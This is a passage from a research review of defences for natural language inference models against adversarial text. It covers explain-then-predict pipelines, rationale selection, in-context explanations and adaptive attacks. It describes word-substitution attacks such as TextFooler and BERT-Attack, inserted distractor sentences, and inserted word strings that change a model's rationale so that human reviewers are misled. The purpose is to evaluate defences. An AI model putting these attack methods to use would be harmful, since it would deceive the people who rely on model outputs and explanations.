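### Splitting the hypothesis instead

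A program can also split the hypothesis, but the premise must then entail every part, so one wrong judgement is enough to lose a correct entailment. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, measured this on SNLI hypotheses containing three facts. A small DeBERTa model recognised 21% of the true entailments under this rule, 45% when the probabilities for the three facts were added up, and 69% when it read the hypothesis whole. The samples were small, since 89% of SNLI hypotheses contain a single fact.

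Larger models have not benefited consistently either. In *MiniCheck*, splitting claims raised GPT-4's score from 75.3% to 75.6% but lowered that of the paper's own best model from 74.7% to 73.3%, at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims into yes-or-no questions hurt language models that spend extra computation on reasoning, mainly because some questions distracted them from the central fact. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part of a claim came with its own evidence and a reliable verdict, but could be useless or harmful without them.

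## Making the model explain before it classifies

A pipeline can also withhold the premise and hypothesis from the classifier. In the explain-then-predict design, one model writes a short explanation of how the two sentences relate, and a second model chooses the label from that explanation alone. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design and the data to train it.

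Suppose the premise is "A Land Rover is being driven across a river" and the hypothesis is "A vehicle is crossing a river". The first model writes the explanation "Land Rover is a vehicle". The second model receives only that explanation and returns "entailment". If an attacker replaces "driven" with a synonym and the first model still writes the same explanation, the label cannot change.

### The e-SNLI explanations

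Camburu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to explain the labels in SNLI. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote an explanation using them. The training pairs have one explanation each, and the validation and test pairs have three. The researchers encouraged self-contained explanations, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women". About 10% of the explanations were still wrong or incomplete, rising to 20% for entailment, where workers often justified only part of the hypothesis.

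Models can use shortcuts to predict labels more easily than to write correct explanations. Some words in SNLI hypotheses suggest a particular label, as "sleeping" does for contradiction, so a model given only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right. A similar model trained to write explanations got only about 7 of 100 explanations right.

Whether the model explains or classifies first affects both its accuracy and the quality of its explanations. When a model chose the label first, its accuracy was 83.96%, practically the same as without explanations, but only 35% of the explanations for its correct labels were correct. When the explanation came first, 64% of these explanations were correct, and accuracy fell to 81.71%. Only explaining first can work as a defence, because otherwise the classifier still reads the attacked text.

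### Testing the pipeline under attack

*Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations* (Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this pipeline resists word substitutions. The first model joins an encoder, which reads the premise and hypothesis, to GPT-2, which writes the explanation. The paper compares four encoders: BERT, RoBERTa and two smaller relatives of BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT. The second model is always a BERT classifier trained on the human explanations in e-SNLI. The baseline is a BERT classifier that reads the premise and hypothesis directly.

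TextFooler and BERT-Attack attacked the whole pipeline by changing either the premise or the hypothesis. TextFooler had 50 candidate synonyms per word and a minimum similarity of 0.7 or 0.75. BERT-Attack had 6 or 8 candidates per word. The table gives accuracy on SNLI in per cent, and its last four columns are pipelines, named after their encoders.

| Attack | BERT alone | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
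|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.13 | 86.72 | 87.97 | 85.45 | 85.15 |
| TextFooler 0.7, premise | 24.93 | 27.76 | 28.74 | 24.20 | 24.08 |
| TextFooler 0.7, hypothesis | 10.33 | 13.86 | 16.31 | 12.68 | 11.83 |
| TextFooler 0.75, premise | 33.22 | 35.20 | 36.18 | 30.92 | 31.10 |
| TextFooler 0.75, hypothesis | 15.89 | 18.60 | 21.85 | 18.19 | 16.73 |
| BERT-Attack 6, premise | 19.26 | 25.18 | 25.40 | 21.92 | 23.37 |
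| BERT-Attack 6, hypothesis | 9.16 | 15.23 | 16.11 | 13.48 | 13.16 |
| BERT-Attack 8, premise | 14.79 | 22.54 | 22.22 | 19.02 | 20.02 |
| BERT-Attack 8, hypothesis | 4.87 | 11.68 | 12.53 | 10.19 | 9.61 |

With the RoBERTa encoder and the looser similarity limit, TextFooler's success rate on hypotheses fell from 88.46% to 81.46%. The most damaging attack was BERT-Attack on hypotheses with 8 candidates per word, and its success rate fell from 94.57% to 85.76%.

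These gains are small, and most attacks still succeed. Compared with BERT alone, the RoBERTa pipeline gets about 60 more items right per 1,000 whose hypotheses TextFooler has attacked, but about 22 fewer right per 1,000 ordinary items. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of all inputs came from an attacker. It also doesn't slow the attacker much, since TextFooler needed 25.9 queries per hypothesis instead of 24.3.

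Attacks on the hypothesis did more damage than attacks on the premise in every setting. Koulakos and colleagues suggest this is because hypotheses are shorter. A changed word in the premise may have no counterpart in the hypothesis, in which case the original reasoning still holds.

### How much of the gain comes from the explanation

RoBERTa is a stronger encoder than BERT, so comparing the RoBERTa pipeline with BERT alone does not isolate the effect of the explanation step. The BERT pipeline is a fairer comparison. Under TextFooler with the looser limit, it gained 3.5 points on hypotheses and lost 3.4 on clean items, compared with a gain of 6.0 and a loss of 2.2 for the RoBERTa pipeline. The BERT pipeline would therefore raise overall accuracy only if about half or more of all inputs came from an attacker. But under the strongest BERT-Attack setting, it gained 6.8 points, compared with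 7.7 for the RoBERTa pipeline, so the encoder explains little of the gain there.

Even the BERT pipeline has about three times as many parameters as the baseline, because it contains two BERT models and a GPT-2. Koulakos and colleagues did not include a better control, which would keep the first model but train it to write only the label.

The pipelines with the two smaller encoders, ALBERT and DistilBERT, sometimes did worse than BERT with no defence. When TextFooler attacked premises under the stricter limit, the ALBERT pipeline was 30.92% accurate, compared with 33.22% for BERT alone, and the attack's success rate was slightly higher too. In the same test, the DistilBERT pipeline's clean and after-attack accuracies imply an attack success rate of 63.5%, compared with 62.9% against BERT alone. The published rate for the DistilBERT pipeline is 61.2%, which is probably an error.

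Koulakos and colleagues conclude that better explanations make the pipeline more robust. In a sample of 100 items, they judged 77.17% of explanations correct with RoBERTa, 76.14% with BERT, 73.33% with ALBERT and 72.53% with DistilBERT. These percentages fit counts of 71 out of 92, 67 out of 88, 66 out of 90 and 66 out of 91, so the best and worst pipelines differ by only about five explanations. Automatic measures of similarity to the human explanations don't support the conclusion either, because ALBERT beat BERT on all four but was less accurate under every attack.

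Training on explanations is also unlikely to make models robust in general. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained over 700 models, some to give only a label and others to give a label followed by an explanation. For NLI, explanations helped BART and GPT-2 models resist shortcuts when there was little training data, but tended to hurt when there was more. T5 models trained with explanations did worse on HANS than those trained without them, at every amount of data.

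With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised the largest BART model's accuracy on HANS from 50.2% to 50.6%, and explanations shuffled between items raised it to 51.0%, where guessing gives 50%. On SNLI items where common shortcuts fail, real explanations added 2.0 points and shuffled ones subtracted 2.5, though both differences are uncertain. These models gave the label before the explanation and faced no attacker, so the results concern the training data more than the pipeline. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) cites two studies that found benefits from training on e-SNLI and three that did not.

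Some of the gain may instead come from hiding information from the attacker. TextFooler and BERT-Attack depend on changes in the classifier's score to guide their search. The first model in the pipeline always writes its most probable next word, so many changes to the input leave the explanation, and therefore the score, exactly the same. The attack then has nothing to guide it, much as with SAFER's vote shares. An attacker with a copy of the pipeline could use the first model's word probabilities, which change even when the explanation doesn't.

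### What the second model cannot check

In some of the published examples, the pipeline works as intended. The premise "A young family enjoys feeling ocean waves lap at their feet" entails the hypothesis "A family is at the beach". Changing "family" to "familia" in the premise led BERT on its own to predict "neutral", but the pipeline still predicted "entailment".

In other examples, a synonym makes the first model write something false. One premise describes an old man posing in front of an advertisement, and the hypothesis is "A man poses in front of an ad". TextFooler changed "man" to "fella" in the premise and "advertisement" to "ad". The first model then wrote "An old fella is not a man", and the second returned "contradiction". For the same original premise and the hypothesis "A man walks by an ad", the correct label is contradiction, but when TextFooler changed "walks" to "strolls",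 the first model wrote "Strolls is another way to say poses. An ad is an advertisement", and the second returned "entailment".

The second model cannot compare these statements with the premise. It was also trained on explanations that people wrote for correct labels, so little in its training taught it to reject false ones. Koulakos and colleagues found that the form of the explanation largely determines the label. "X is Y" leads to entailment, "X is not Y" to contradiction, and "X is not necessarily Y" to neutral.

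Not every changed label in the examples is a mistake. In one example, the premise has a choir singing "at a church" and the hypothesis has a choir singing at a baseball game. TextFooler changed the end of the premise to "at a clerical", among other edits, and the label changed from contradiction to neutral. Neutral is a reasonable answer because the new premise no longer gives a clear location.

Even a correct explanation may not determine the label. The premise "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and contradicts "There is no person in the park". "A woman is a person" is a correct explanation in both cases. The second model receives the same text both times, so it must return the same label and get one of the two wrong. Camburu and colleagues point out that one could instead explain the contradiction by writing that the park cannot be without people if a woman is there,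 but then the wording reveals the label.

Human explanations usually reveal the label. A BERT classifier that received only the explanations written for the SNLI test items was 97.47% accurate. The "woman in the park" problem must therefore be rare in e-SNLI, though the figure does not cover explanations a model writes under attack.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020) go further in *NILE*, concluding that the first model must work out the correct label before it can write an explanation of it. The second model then only has to recognise which kind of explanation it has received. On this view, the first model does the inference and passes on its conclusion in a sentence, much as a rewriter can when it sees both texts. An attacker only has to fool the first model, which reads the altered words directly.

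Kumar and Talukdar's alternative has three generators, each of which writes an explanation for a different label, and a RoBERTa classifier that scores the three explanations alongside the original sentences. To test whether the classifier used the explanations' content, they replaced each explanation with one for the same label from another item. Accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the classifier was mostly using the explanations' form. After they trained it to score mismatched explanations lower, the same swap cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%. The training makes the classifier depend on the explanations' content, but the design also gives it the original sentences again, so an attacker's changes to them can reach it. They did not test the system under attack.

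### Leaving photo captions behind

Making the model explain first lowers accuracy by two to five points on clean SNLI items, but the loss may be much larger on other text. Kumar and Talukdar trained an explain-then-predict pipeline on SNLI and tested it on matched MNLI items. Its accuracy was 56.11%, compared with 79.29% for a RoBERTa classifier that had the same training but read the sentences directly. On SNLI itself, the scores were closer, at 86.22% and 91.49%.

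The explanations also got much worse. In a sample of 100 MNLI items, the pipeline gave 48 correct labels, and annotators accepted fewer than half of the accompanying explanations. On SNLI, they accepted over 90%. Explanations about photo captions often need only one everyday fact, such as that a Land Rover is a vehicle, whereas a government report may need a kind of explanation that e-SNLI doesn't contain. Koulakos and colleagues tested only on SNLI, so their results don't show whether the pipeline would help with such text.

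### Explanations that contradict each other

If the first model had stable knowledge about the world, it would not write that snowboarding is an outdoor activity for one hypothesis and deny it for the next. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, searched for such contradictions in the best explain-then-predict model from the e-SNLI paper. Their method has four steps:

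1. Take an explanation the model has written and turn it into its opposite, by deleting "not" or by recasting it in a form typical of another label.
2. Give the premise and the reversed explanation to a second network, which has learned to write a hypothesis to match.
3. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis.
4. Count a contradiction if the model writes one of the reversed explanations word for word.

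One premise was "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair". The model labelled the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow" as "entailment" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside". It labelled "The guy is outside" as "contradiction", with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside".

The search started from 9,824 test items and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.51% of the test set. The true number is probably higher because the method counts only exact matches. But contradictions did not turn up by chance, and three attempts to find some by hand failed.

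Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, used a faster search and found more contradictions in a newer model, WT5-base, a version of T5 trained to explain its answers. Their search reversed explanations by adding or removing "not" and by swapping in opposites and unrelated nouns from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. It found contradictions for 12.88% of e-SNLI test items in 40 minutes, whereas the 2019 method found them for 2.19% in ten days. For the three-generator system by Kumar and Talukdar, the new search found them for 3.13%.

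Jang and colleagues also tried adding relevant facts from ConceptNet to the input, such as that a dirt bike is a kind of motorcycle. This lowered the rate from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5-base and from 3.13% to 2.42% for the three-generator system. Only the second reduction was statistically significant.

They also warn that better explanations are not always more consistent. In their example, a test of everyday knowledge, people preferred WT5-base's explanations to another model's, but the search found more contradictions in WT5-base's. On e-SNLI, the system with the better explanations was also more consistent.

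Unlike word substitution, these searches can change the meaning of the hypothesis. In an explain-then-predict pipeline, a false explanation usually leads to a false label, as in the snowboarding example. An attacker who can write the whole hypothesis could exploit this.

### Selecting evidence instead of writing it

A model can also explain itself by selecting part of the input, called a rationale. One model marks the sentences or words that matter, and a second receives only those. The first model cannot invent a fact such as "An old fella is not a man", because it can only select text from the input. If an attacker adds a misleading sentence, the first model may leave it out.

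Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this on five tasks. None used SNLI or MNLI, and the closest task was fact-checking on FEVER, where the model checks a claim against a passage. Their fixed attack adds one sentence to the passage that resembles the claim but has no bearing on it. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", it adds "Jason Bourne was unmarried".

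The table compares a BERT model that reads the whole input with models trained to select parts of it using two methods, VIB and SPECTRA. The figures show performance before and after the attack, measured as percentage accuracy except for SQuAD, which uses F1.

| Task | Reads everything | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, fact-checking | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC, questions on a passage | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
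| SQuAD, questions on a passage | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that selecting a rationale generally makes models more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fall less under attack. But some of these models started from lower scores. Selection clearly improved accuracy under attack only on beer reviews and, with VIB, on FEVER. It made almost no difference on MultiRC and reduced accuracy on SQuAD and hotel reviews.

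Selection failed on hotel reviews because the added sentences used words that matter for the task. The reviews concern cleanliness, and when the attack added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB included the adjective in its rationale 98.5% of the time. On SQuAD, the position of the added sentence also mattered. VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came at the end of the passage, but to 40.9 when it came at the beginning.

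Training on human-marked rationales did not help. On FEVER, with the attack at the start of the passage, the trained model selected the true evidence more often, but it also selected the attack sentence in 88% of cases, compared with 56% without this training. Chen and colleagues had more success with a simpler method, in which they inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the model to leave them out. VIB's accuracy on FEVER then fell only from 87.6% to 87.0% under attack, even though the random sentences did not resemble the attack.

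This defence suits long premises with added text, where it has much the same effect as splitting the premise into sentences. It is less useful against TextFooler, which changes the important words, because a model that picks out those words will pass the attacker's substitutes to the classifier. Selecting words is also risky on a single caption, because the model may leave out "not".

### Attacking the rationale and leaving the label alone

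Rationales are attractive partly because a person can check them. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, targeted this check by searching for meaningless strings of words that change the rationale but not the label. The attacker needs full access to the model to find the strings, but can then insert the same ones into any input. In the main tests, the researchers inserted five groups of five words.

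On beer reviews, SPECTRA's accuracy fell only from 91.67% to 91.13%, but its rationales' agreement with those marked by people fell from 38.56 to 26.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. The model selected about half of the inserted words. By contrast, a handwritten sentence of the kind Chen and colleagues used cut accuracy from 91.07% to 76.92% but lowered agreement only from 38.30 to 37.04.

A reviewer who trusted labels with sensible rationales would therefore accept many of the wrong answers caused by the handwritten sentence, and might reject correct ones after the other attack. Zhang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in five models on five datasets, including FEVER. Neither using BERT instead of an older kind of encoder nor training on human rationales prevented the damage. The strings also worked on models other than the one they were made for, though less well.

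## Putting explanations into the prompts of large language models

A two-stage explanation pipeline needs hundreds of thousands of human explanations for training, but a large language model can learn the format from a handful in its prompt. This is called in-context learning. The user puts a few solved examples before the new item, and the model continues the pattern. Its parameters stay the same, so changing the prompt undoes the effect.

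The table shows a short NLI prompt in two versions. A real one would contain several examples.

| Part of the prompt | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Example premise | A man is waiting for a bus. | A man is waiting for a bus. |
| Example hypothesis | The man is asleep at home. | The man is asleep at home. |
| Example explanation | None | Someone waiting for a bus is not asleep at home. |
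| Example label | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| New premise | Two nurses are eating lunch in the hospital garden. | Two nurses are eating lunch in the hospital garden. |
| New hypothesis | Two people are outdoors. | Two people are outdoors. |
| What the model writes | A label | An explanation, then a label |

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. It still has access to the premise and hypothesis when it chooses the label, unlike the second model in the two-stage pipeline. It can therefore ignore a bad explanation, but an attacker's changes can also affect the label directly.

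### Turning three human explanations into many

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, used a few human explanations to generate more. They showed GPT-3.5 three items from e-SNLI, one for each label, with their human explanations. They then gave it another training item with its correct label and asked for a concise reason for that label. They put eight items with explanations generated this way into the prompt of the model under test, and repeated each test four times with different examples.

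They tested five models on eight adversarial datasets, seven for NLI and one, PAWS, for paraphrase detection. The table gives accuracy in per cent with plain examples and then with generated explanations. It also includes SNLI for comparison.

| Test set | What makes it hard | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | Vicuna 30B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Ordinary items | 59.8 → 61.8 | 67.1 → 74.2 | 65.2 → 65.0 | 69.3 → 74.2 | 71.9 → 75.5 |
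| HANS | Overlap in wording | 54.0 → 58.2 | 71.0 → 77.4 | 69.4 → 74.5 | 65.7 → 73.3 | 72.4 → 76.0 |
| ISCS | Single words suggest the wrong label | 51.9 → 57.2 | 63.4 → 67.0 | 62.7 → 65.5 | 63.1 → 57.7 | 64.4 → 74.9 |
| NaN | Negation of part of a sentence | 55.0 → 62.4 | 65.7 → 67.7 | 61.4 → 66.3 | 61.5 → 65.9 | 70.0 → 73.1 |
| Stress tests | Added phrases and misspellings | 44.4 → 55.2 | 60.5 → 69.3 | 58.7 → 64.8 | 58.8 → 63.1 | 62.1 → 73.3 |
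| PICD | SNLI hypotheses that suggest the wrong label | 58.2 → 59.2 | 64.8 → 70.0 | 67.1 → 61.6 | 67.6 → 70.6 | 64.0 → 76.9 |
| PISP | MNLI hypotheses with misleading surface patterns | 23.0 → 47.6 | 48.4 → 65.6 | 50.9 → 65.9 | 48.5 → 55.8 | 51.2 → 75.5 |
| ANLI | Written to fool models | 39.8 → 46.9 | 47.1 → 52.1 | 50.0 → 57.5 | 54.2 → 59.2 | 56.1 → 59.6 |
| PAWS | Questions that share words but differ in meaning | 68.3 → 72.5 | 57.7 → 61.5 | 69.7 → 70.0 | 44.5 → 46.5 | 42.9 → 54.0 |

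He and colleagues report that adding explanations improves accuracy by over 6%. Averaged over the eight adversarial sets and five models, the gain is 6.5 percentage points, ranging from 3.5 for Llama 2 to 10.0 for GPT-3.5. Excluding the PISP set reduces the average gain to 4.9 points. Explanations lowered accuracy by more than five points in two cases, Llama 2 on ISCS and Vicuna on PICD. Larger Llama 2 models gained more than smaller ones, but the largest gained less than the two 7-billion-parameter models from other families, so size does not fully explain the differences in gains.

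The only loss of accuracy from adding the explanations on SNLI was 0.2 points. But even with them, GPT-3.5 scored 75.5%, while a fine-tuned BERT scores about 90%. Replacing a small classifier with one of these models would therefore have reduced accuracy on SNLI's photo captions far more than most of the preprocessing defences do.

All eight sets are fixed. Only the stress tests resemble an attack, and on these, explanations raised every model's score by 4.3 to 11.2 points. He and colleagues did not run TextFooler or any other attack that searches for an error.

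### Short explanations work better

Human explanations on their own were much less useful. Across all the test sets, including the ordinary ones, they raised average accuracy for Mistral and GPT-3.5 but lowered it for the other three models. Llama 2, for example, averaged 60.3% with plain examples, 57.7% with human explanations and 63.6% with generated ones.

He and colleagues attribute the difference to style. Many e-SNLI explanations repeat the premise and hypothesis in an "if ... then" sentence, and the models copied this pattern. For the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her", Zephyr produced "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her". When the prompt contained generated explanations instead, it wrote that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. This is hardly a deeper argument, but it states the relation between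 the sentences, so the label follows directly.

The length of the explanations also affected accuracy. When GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations without seeing the three human ones, they were longer, and four of the five models did worse with them than with no explanations. When He and colleagues then asked for shorter ones, which averaged 27 tokens, Mistral's average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 56.2%, close to the 57.1% it reached with the original method. The three human explanations may have helped mainly by keeping GPT-3.5's explanations short.

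Explanations helped most when the examples in the prompt did not resemble the test items. On ANLI's first round, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 52.6% to 65.0% when the examples came from SNLI, but only from 62.4% to 68.5% when they came from ANLI itself. In the second round, the gains were 9.3 points with SNLI examples and 2.7 points with ANLI examples.

### Why similar examples can mislead

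Another way to improve a prompt is to search the training data for examples that resemble each new item. He and colleagues tried three such methods, using plain examples because explaining every training item would have cost too much. With GPT-3.5, the best of them scored 77.4% on SNLI, against 75.5% for generated explanations. On the seven adversarial NLI sets it averaged 59.5%, below both generated explanations (69.8%) and randomly chosen plain examples (61.4%).

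He and colleagues report a disadvantage of more than 8% for similar examples. In their results for Zephyr and GPT-3.5, it ranges from 4.0 to 13.8 points, depending on the method and the model. This is probably because the search finds examples with similar wording, and many adversarial items are worded like ordinary ones that have a different label. For a HANS item whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words, the search would retrieve training pairs with the same overlap, most of which are entailments. Adding explanations to the similar examples might correct this, but the experiment did not include that combination.

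### Reading explanations or writing them

When a prompt includes explanations, the model is given the reason for each example's label and also generates its own explanation before answering. Either change could account for the gain.

He and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations matters by shuffling them among the eight examples, so that each described the wrong pair. They also tried unrelated human explanations. In both cases GPT-3.5 did substantially worse than with no explanations, so a longer prompt and answer are not enough to produce the gain.

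This still does not separate the two causes, because a model that has just read eight irrelevant explanations will probably write an irrelevant one itself. Separating them would take two further tests that He and colleagues' comparisons do not include. One would show the model good explanations but have it write only a label. The other would show it examples with labels but no explanations and ask it to reason before answering.

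Some evidence from mathematics suggests that writing out the reasoning matters. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models write out their reasoning even when told to give only the answer. Adding five solved examples without working to the prompt almost stopped this. On school maths problems, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy fell by 5.67 points. When the researchers cut every answer off after a few words, so that no model could reason in writing, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points.

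The plain examples in He and colleagues' baseline may likewise have discouraged the models from reasoning. If so, some of the 6.5-point gain came from removing those examples, and simply asking the models to reason first might have achieved as much. The effect was probably smaller with the models of 2023, which were less inclined to reason unless asked.

### Scores on ANLI and numerical NLI

Later models do better on ANLI and can do so without explanations. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three commercial models on 10,000 SNLI items and compared them with smaller classifiers trained on all of SNLI. The table gives accuracy on ANLI in per cent.

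| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | All of SNLI | 42.9 | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | All of SNLI | 53.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| Command R | 10,000 SNLI items | 63.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 SNLI items | 66.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 SNLI items | 72.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 items, some replaced with harder generated ones | 76.3 | 66.7 | 64.2 |

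Gemini did better on the second and third rounds of ANLI than the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on ANLI, although Gemini's training items were mostly photo captions.

Stacey and colleagues found that fine-tuning made two large language models less accurate on unfamiliar data. With a few examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, Gemini averaged 76.9% over six hard test sets, three of which were the ANLI rounds. Fine-tuning lowered this average to 65.9%, while raising accuracy on SNLI from 82.4% to 92.6%. It also lowered GPT-4o-mini's average on the hard sets from 64.8% to 59.6%. These results support prompting over fine-tuning when the inputs will differ from the training data, but Stacey and colleagues did not test whether explanations in the prompt would have helped further.

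A few examples in the prompt are often enough. Madaan and colleagues found that their Llama and Mistral models did poorly on most NLI sets with no examples, did much better with one, and improved only slightly beyond three or four. Since these were base models, the first example may have mainly shown them what the task was.

Numbers remain a weak point, at least for smaller models. In *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025) tested 49 open models with up to about 12 billion parameters. The large language models clearly outperformed fine-tuned classifiers only in arithmetic, where Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 65.1% and DeBERTa-v3 scored 45.1%. On sentences with phrases such as "more than 20", DeBERTa-v3 led by 68.9% to 63.2%.

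On those sentences, most models recognised fewer than 30% of the neutral pairs. For example, "The queue is less than 80 metres long" neither implies nor rules out "The queue is less than 20 metres long", but a model may still label the pair as entailment or contradiction. Mahendra and colleagues did not give the models examples or ask for reasoning, which would be the obvious things to try.

### Models that reason at length

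A more thorough approach is to train the model to reason before it labels. *Pushing the Boundary on Natural Language Inference* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) does this with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The model writes several answers to each item, each with its reasoning, and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This method needs correct labels but no human-written explanations, so the researchers could train on ANLI.

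The 32-billion-parameter model set new records on 7 of 11 adversarial test sets from ANLI, HANS and two other collections. Some of the earlier records came from a method that trained models to give a label and then explain it. When Miralles-González and colleagues repeated that method, they got much lower scores, and their own model led on all 11 sets when compared with those scores.

Developers of frontier models seldom publish NLI scores. Madaan and colleagues found that, of the major releases up to 2024, only GPT-3's included one. Evidence about current reasoning models therefore comes mostly from related tasks, and it is mixed.

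*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) is the closest paper to HANS. It tests whether models follow the grammar of nested sentences or guess from what is plausible. It reports that on hard questions about deeply nested, implausible sentences, Claude's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 60.8% when it could think before answering. Reasoning should help in the same way with "The doctor near the actor danced", where the model has to work out who danced.

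Chain-of-thought reasoning helps less on the many NLI items that need only one step. Kurtulush (2026) found in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that this reasoning added between 0 and 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions that take few steps, and helped more on problems that take many. On that basis, numerical NLI would gain more than NLI based on photo captions.

Reasoning can also make a model's answers differ from human labels. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), thinking makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally. In conversation, "Some of the nurses left early" suggests that not all of them did, so an annotator might mark "Not all of the nurses left early" as entailed. The literal premise leaves this open, so a model that reasons more strictly would answer "neutral" and be marked wrong despite making no logical error.

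### Whether added explanations still help

Worked examples may harm the performance of models that already reason at length. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. One example lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8%. The models often treated the new problem as identical to the example and copied its steps.

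NLI seems especially prone to this error, because two pairs can differ by one word and have different labels. An explanation of why "A man is waiting" entails "A person is waiting" could mislead a model when the two sentences are swapped. Wang and colleagues reduced the harm by having the model extract a general strategy from the example and then solve the new problem without seeing the example. On the mathematics competition, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34% with no examples to 48%. Nobody seems to have tried this method on NLI.

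Results with other models conflict. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that models given examples in the prompt did better when they answered directly than when they wrote a rationale first. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations improved accuracy. One human explanation worked better than one generated explanation, the reverse of He and colleagues' result, but five generated explanations worked best.

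Repeating the 2023 comparison on today's best models would be difficult. Ariel and colleagues point out that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Even the plain prompt would therefore produce reasoning, so a new test could measure only what the explanations add to that reasoning. If they add very little, a user can leave them out to save space in the prompt.

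### Test sets the models may have seen

HANS and ANLI have been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on their labelled items. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the commercial models they tested.

He and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the test items by giving each model the first part of an item and seeing whether it could complete the rest word for word. The models could do this for fewer than 0.001% of items. That rules out large-scale recitation, but a model could still have learned an item's label without being able to recite its text.

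Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they knew what was in the training data. They compared accuracy on the full test sets with accuracy on the items that did not overlap with that data, and found virtually no benefit from overlap. The comparison is weak for ANLI because few items were free of overlap. Almost every item shared at least one run of eight tokens with the training data, probably through premises taken from public texts. The result also does not cover commercial models trained on other data.

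New items would avoid the problem. A program can easily make them for HANS by filling its templates with different words, though a model trained on HANS may have learned the templates too. For ANLI, people would have to write new hypotheses intended to fool a current model, which would also make the test harder.

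## Whether the measured gains hold up

Three common testing choices can each make a preprocessing or pipeline defence look better than it is. Many of the measured gains come from tests with attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Many tests also assume that an altered text keeps its original label. Few include a classifier retrained to resist the attack, although Goyal and colleagues find that most work on defending language systems relies on such training.

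### Attacks built for the defence

The strongest evidence on adaptive attacks comes from research outside text. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, 12 for images and one for speech recognition. The designers of nearly all of them had already tested them against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues bypassed every one, usually with a simpler attack than the designers' own.

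The case closest to text preprocessing is ME-Net, which discards a large random share of an image's pixels, estimates the missing ones and classifies the result. Li, Song and Qiu's masking defence does much the same with words. ME-Net was 35% accurate under its designers' attack, but that attack calculated each change to the image from a single random choice of pixels. Averaging over 40 random choices at every step cut accuracy to 15%. A version also trained on adversarial examples fell from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives over 40%, so the combination was less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

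Detectors and combined defences did no better. One detector rejected images whose label changed under random noise or that were unusually hard to push towards another label. Tramèr and colleagues made images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, then blended each with its original until it passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the images. Another defence took a vote among three networks, and a basic attack on their average prediction reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

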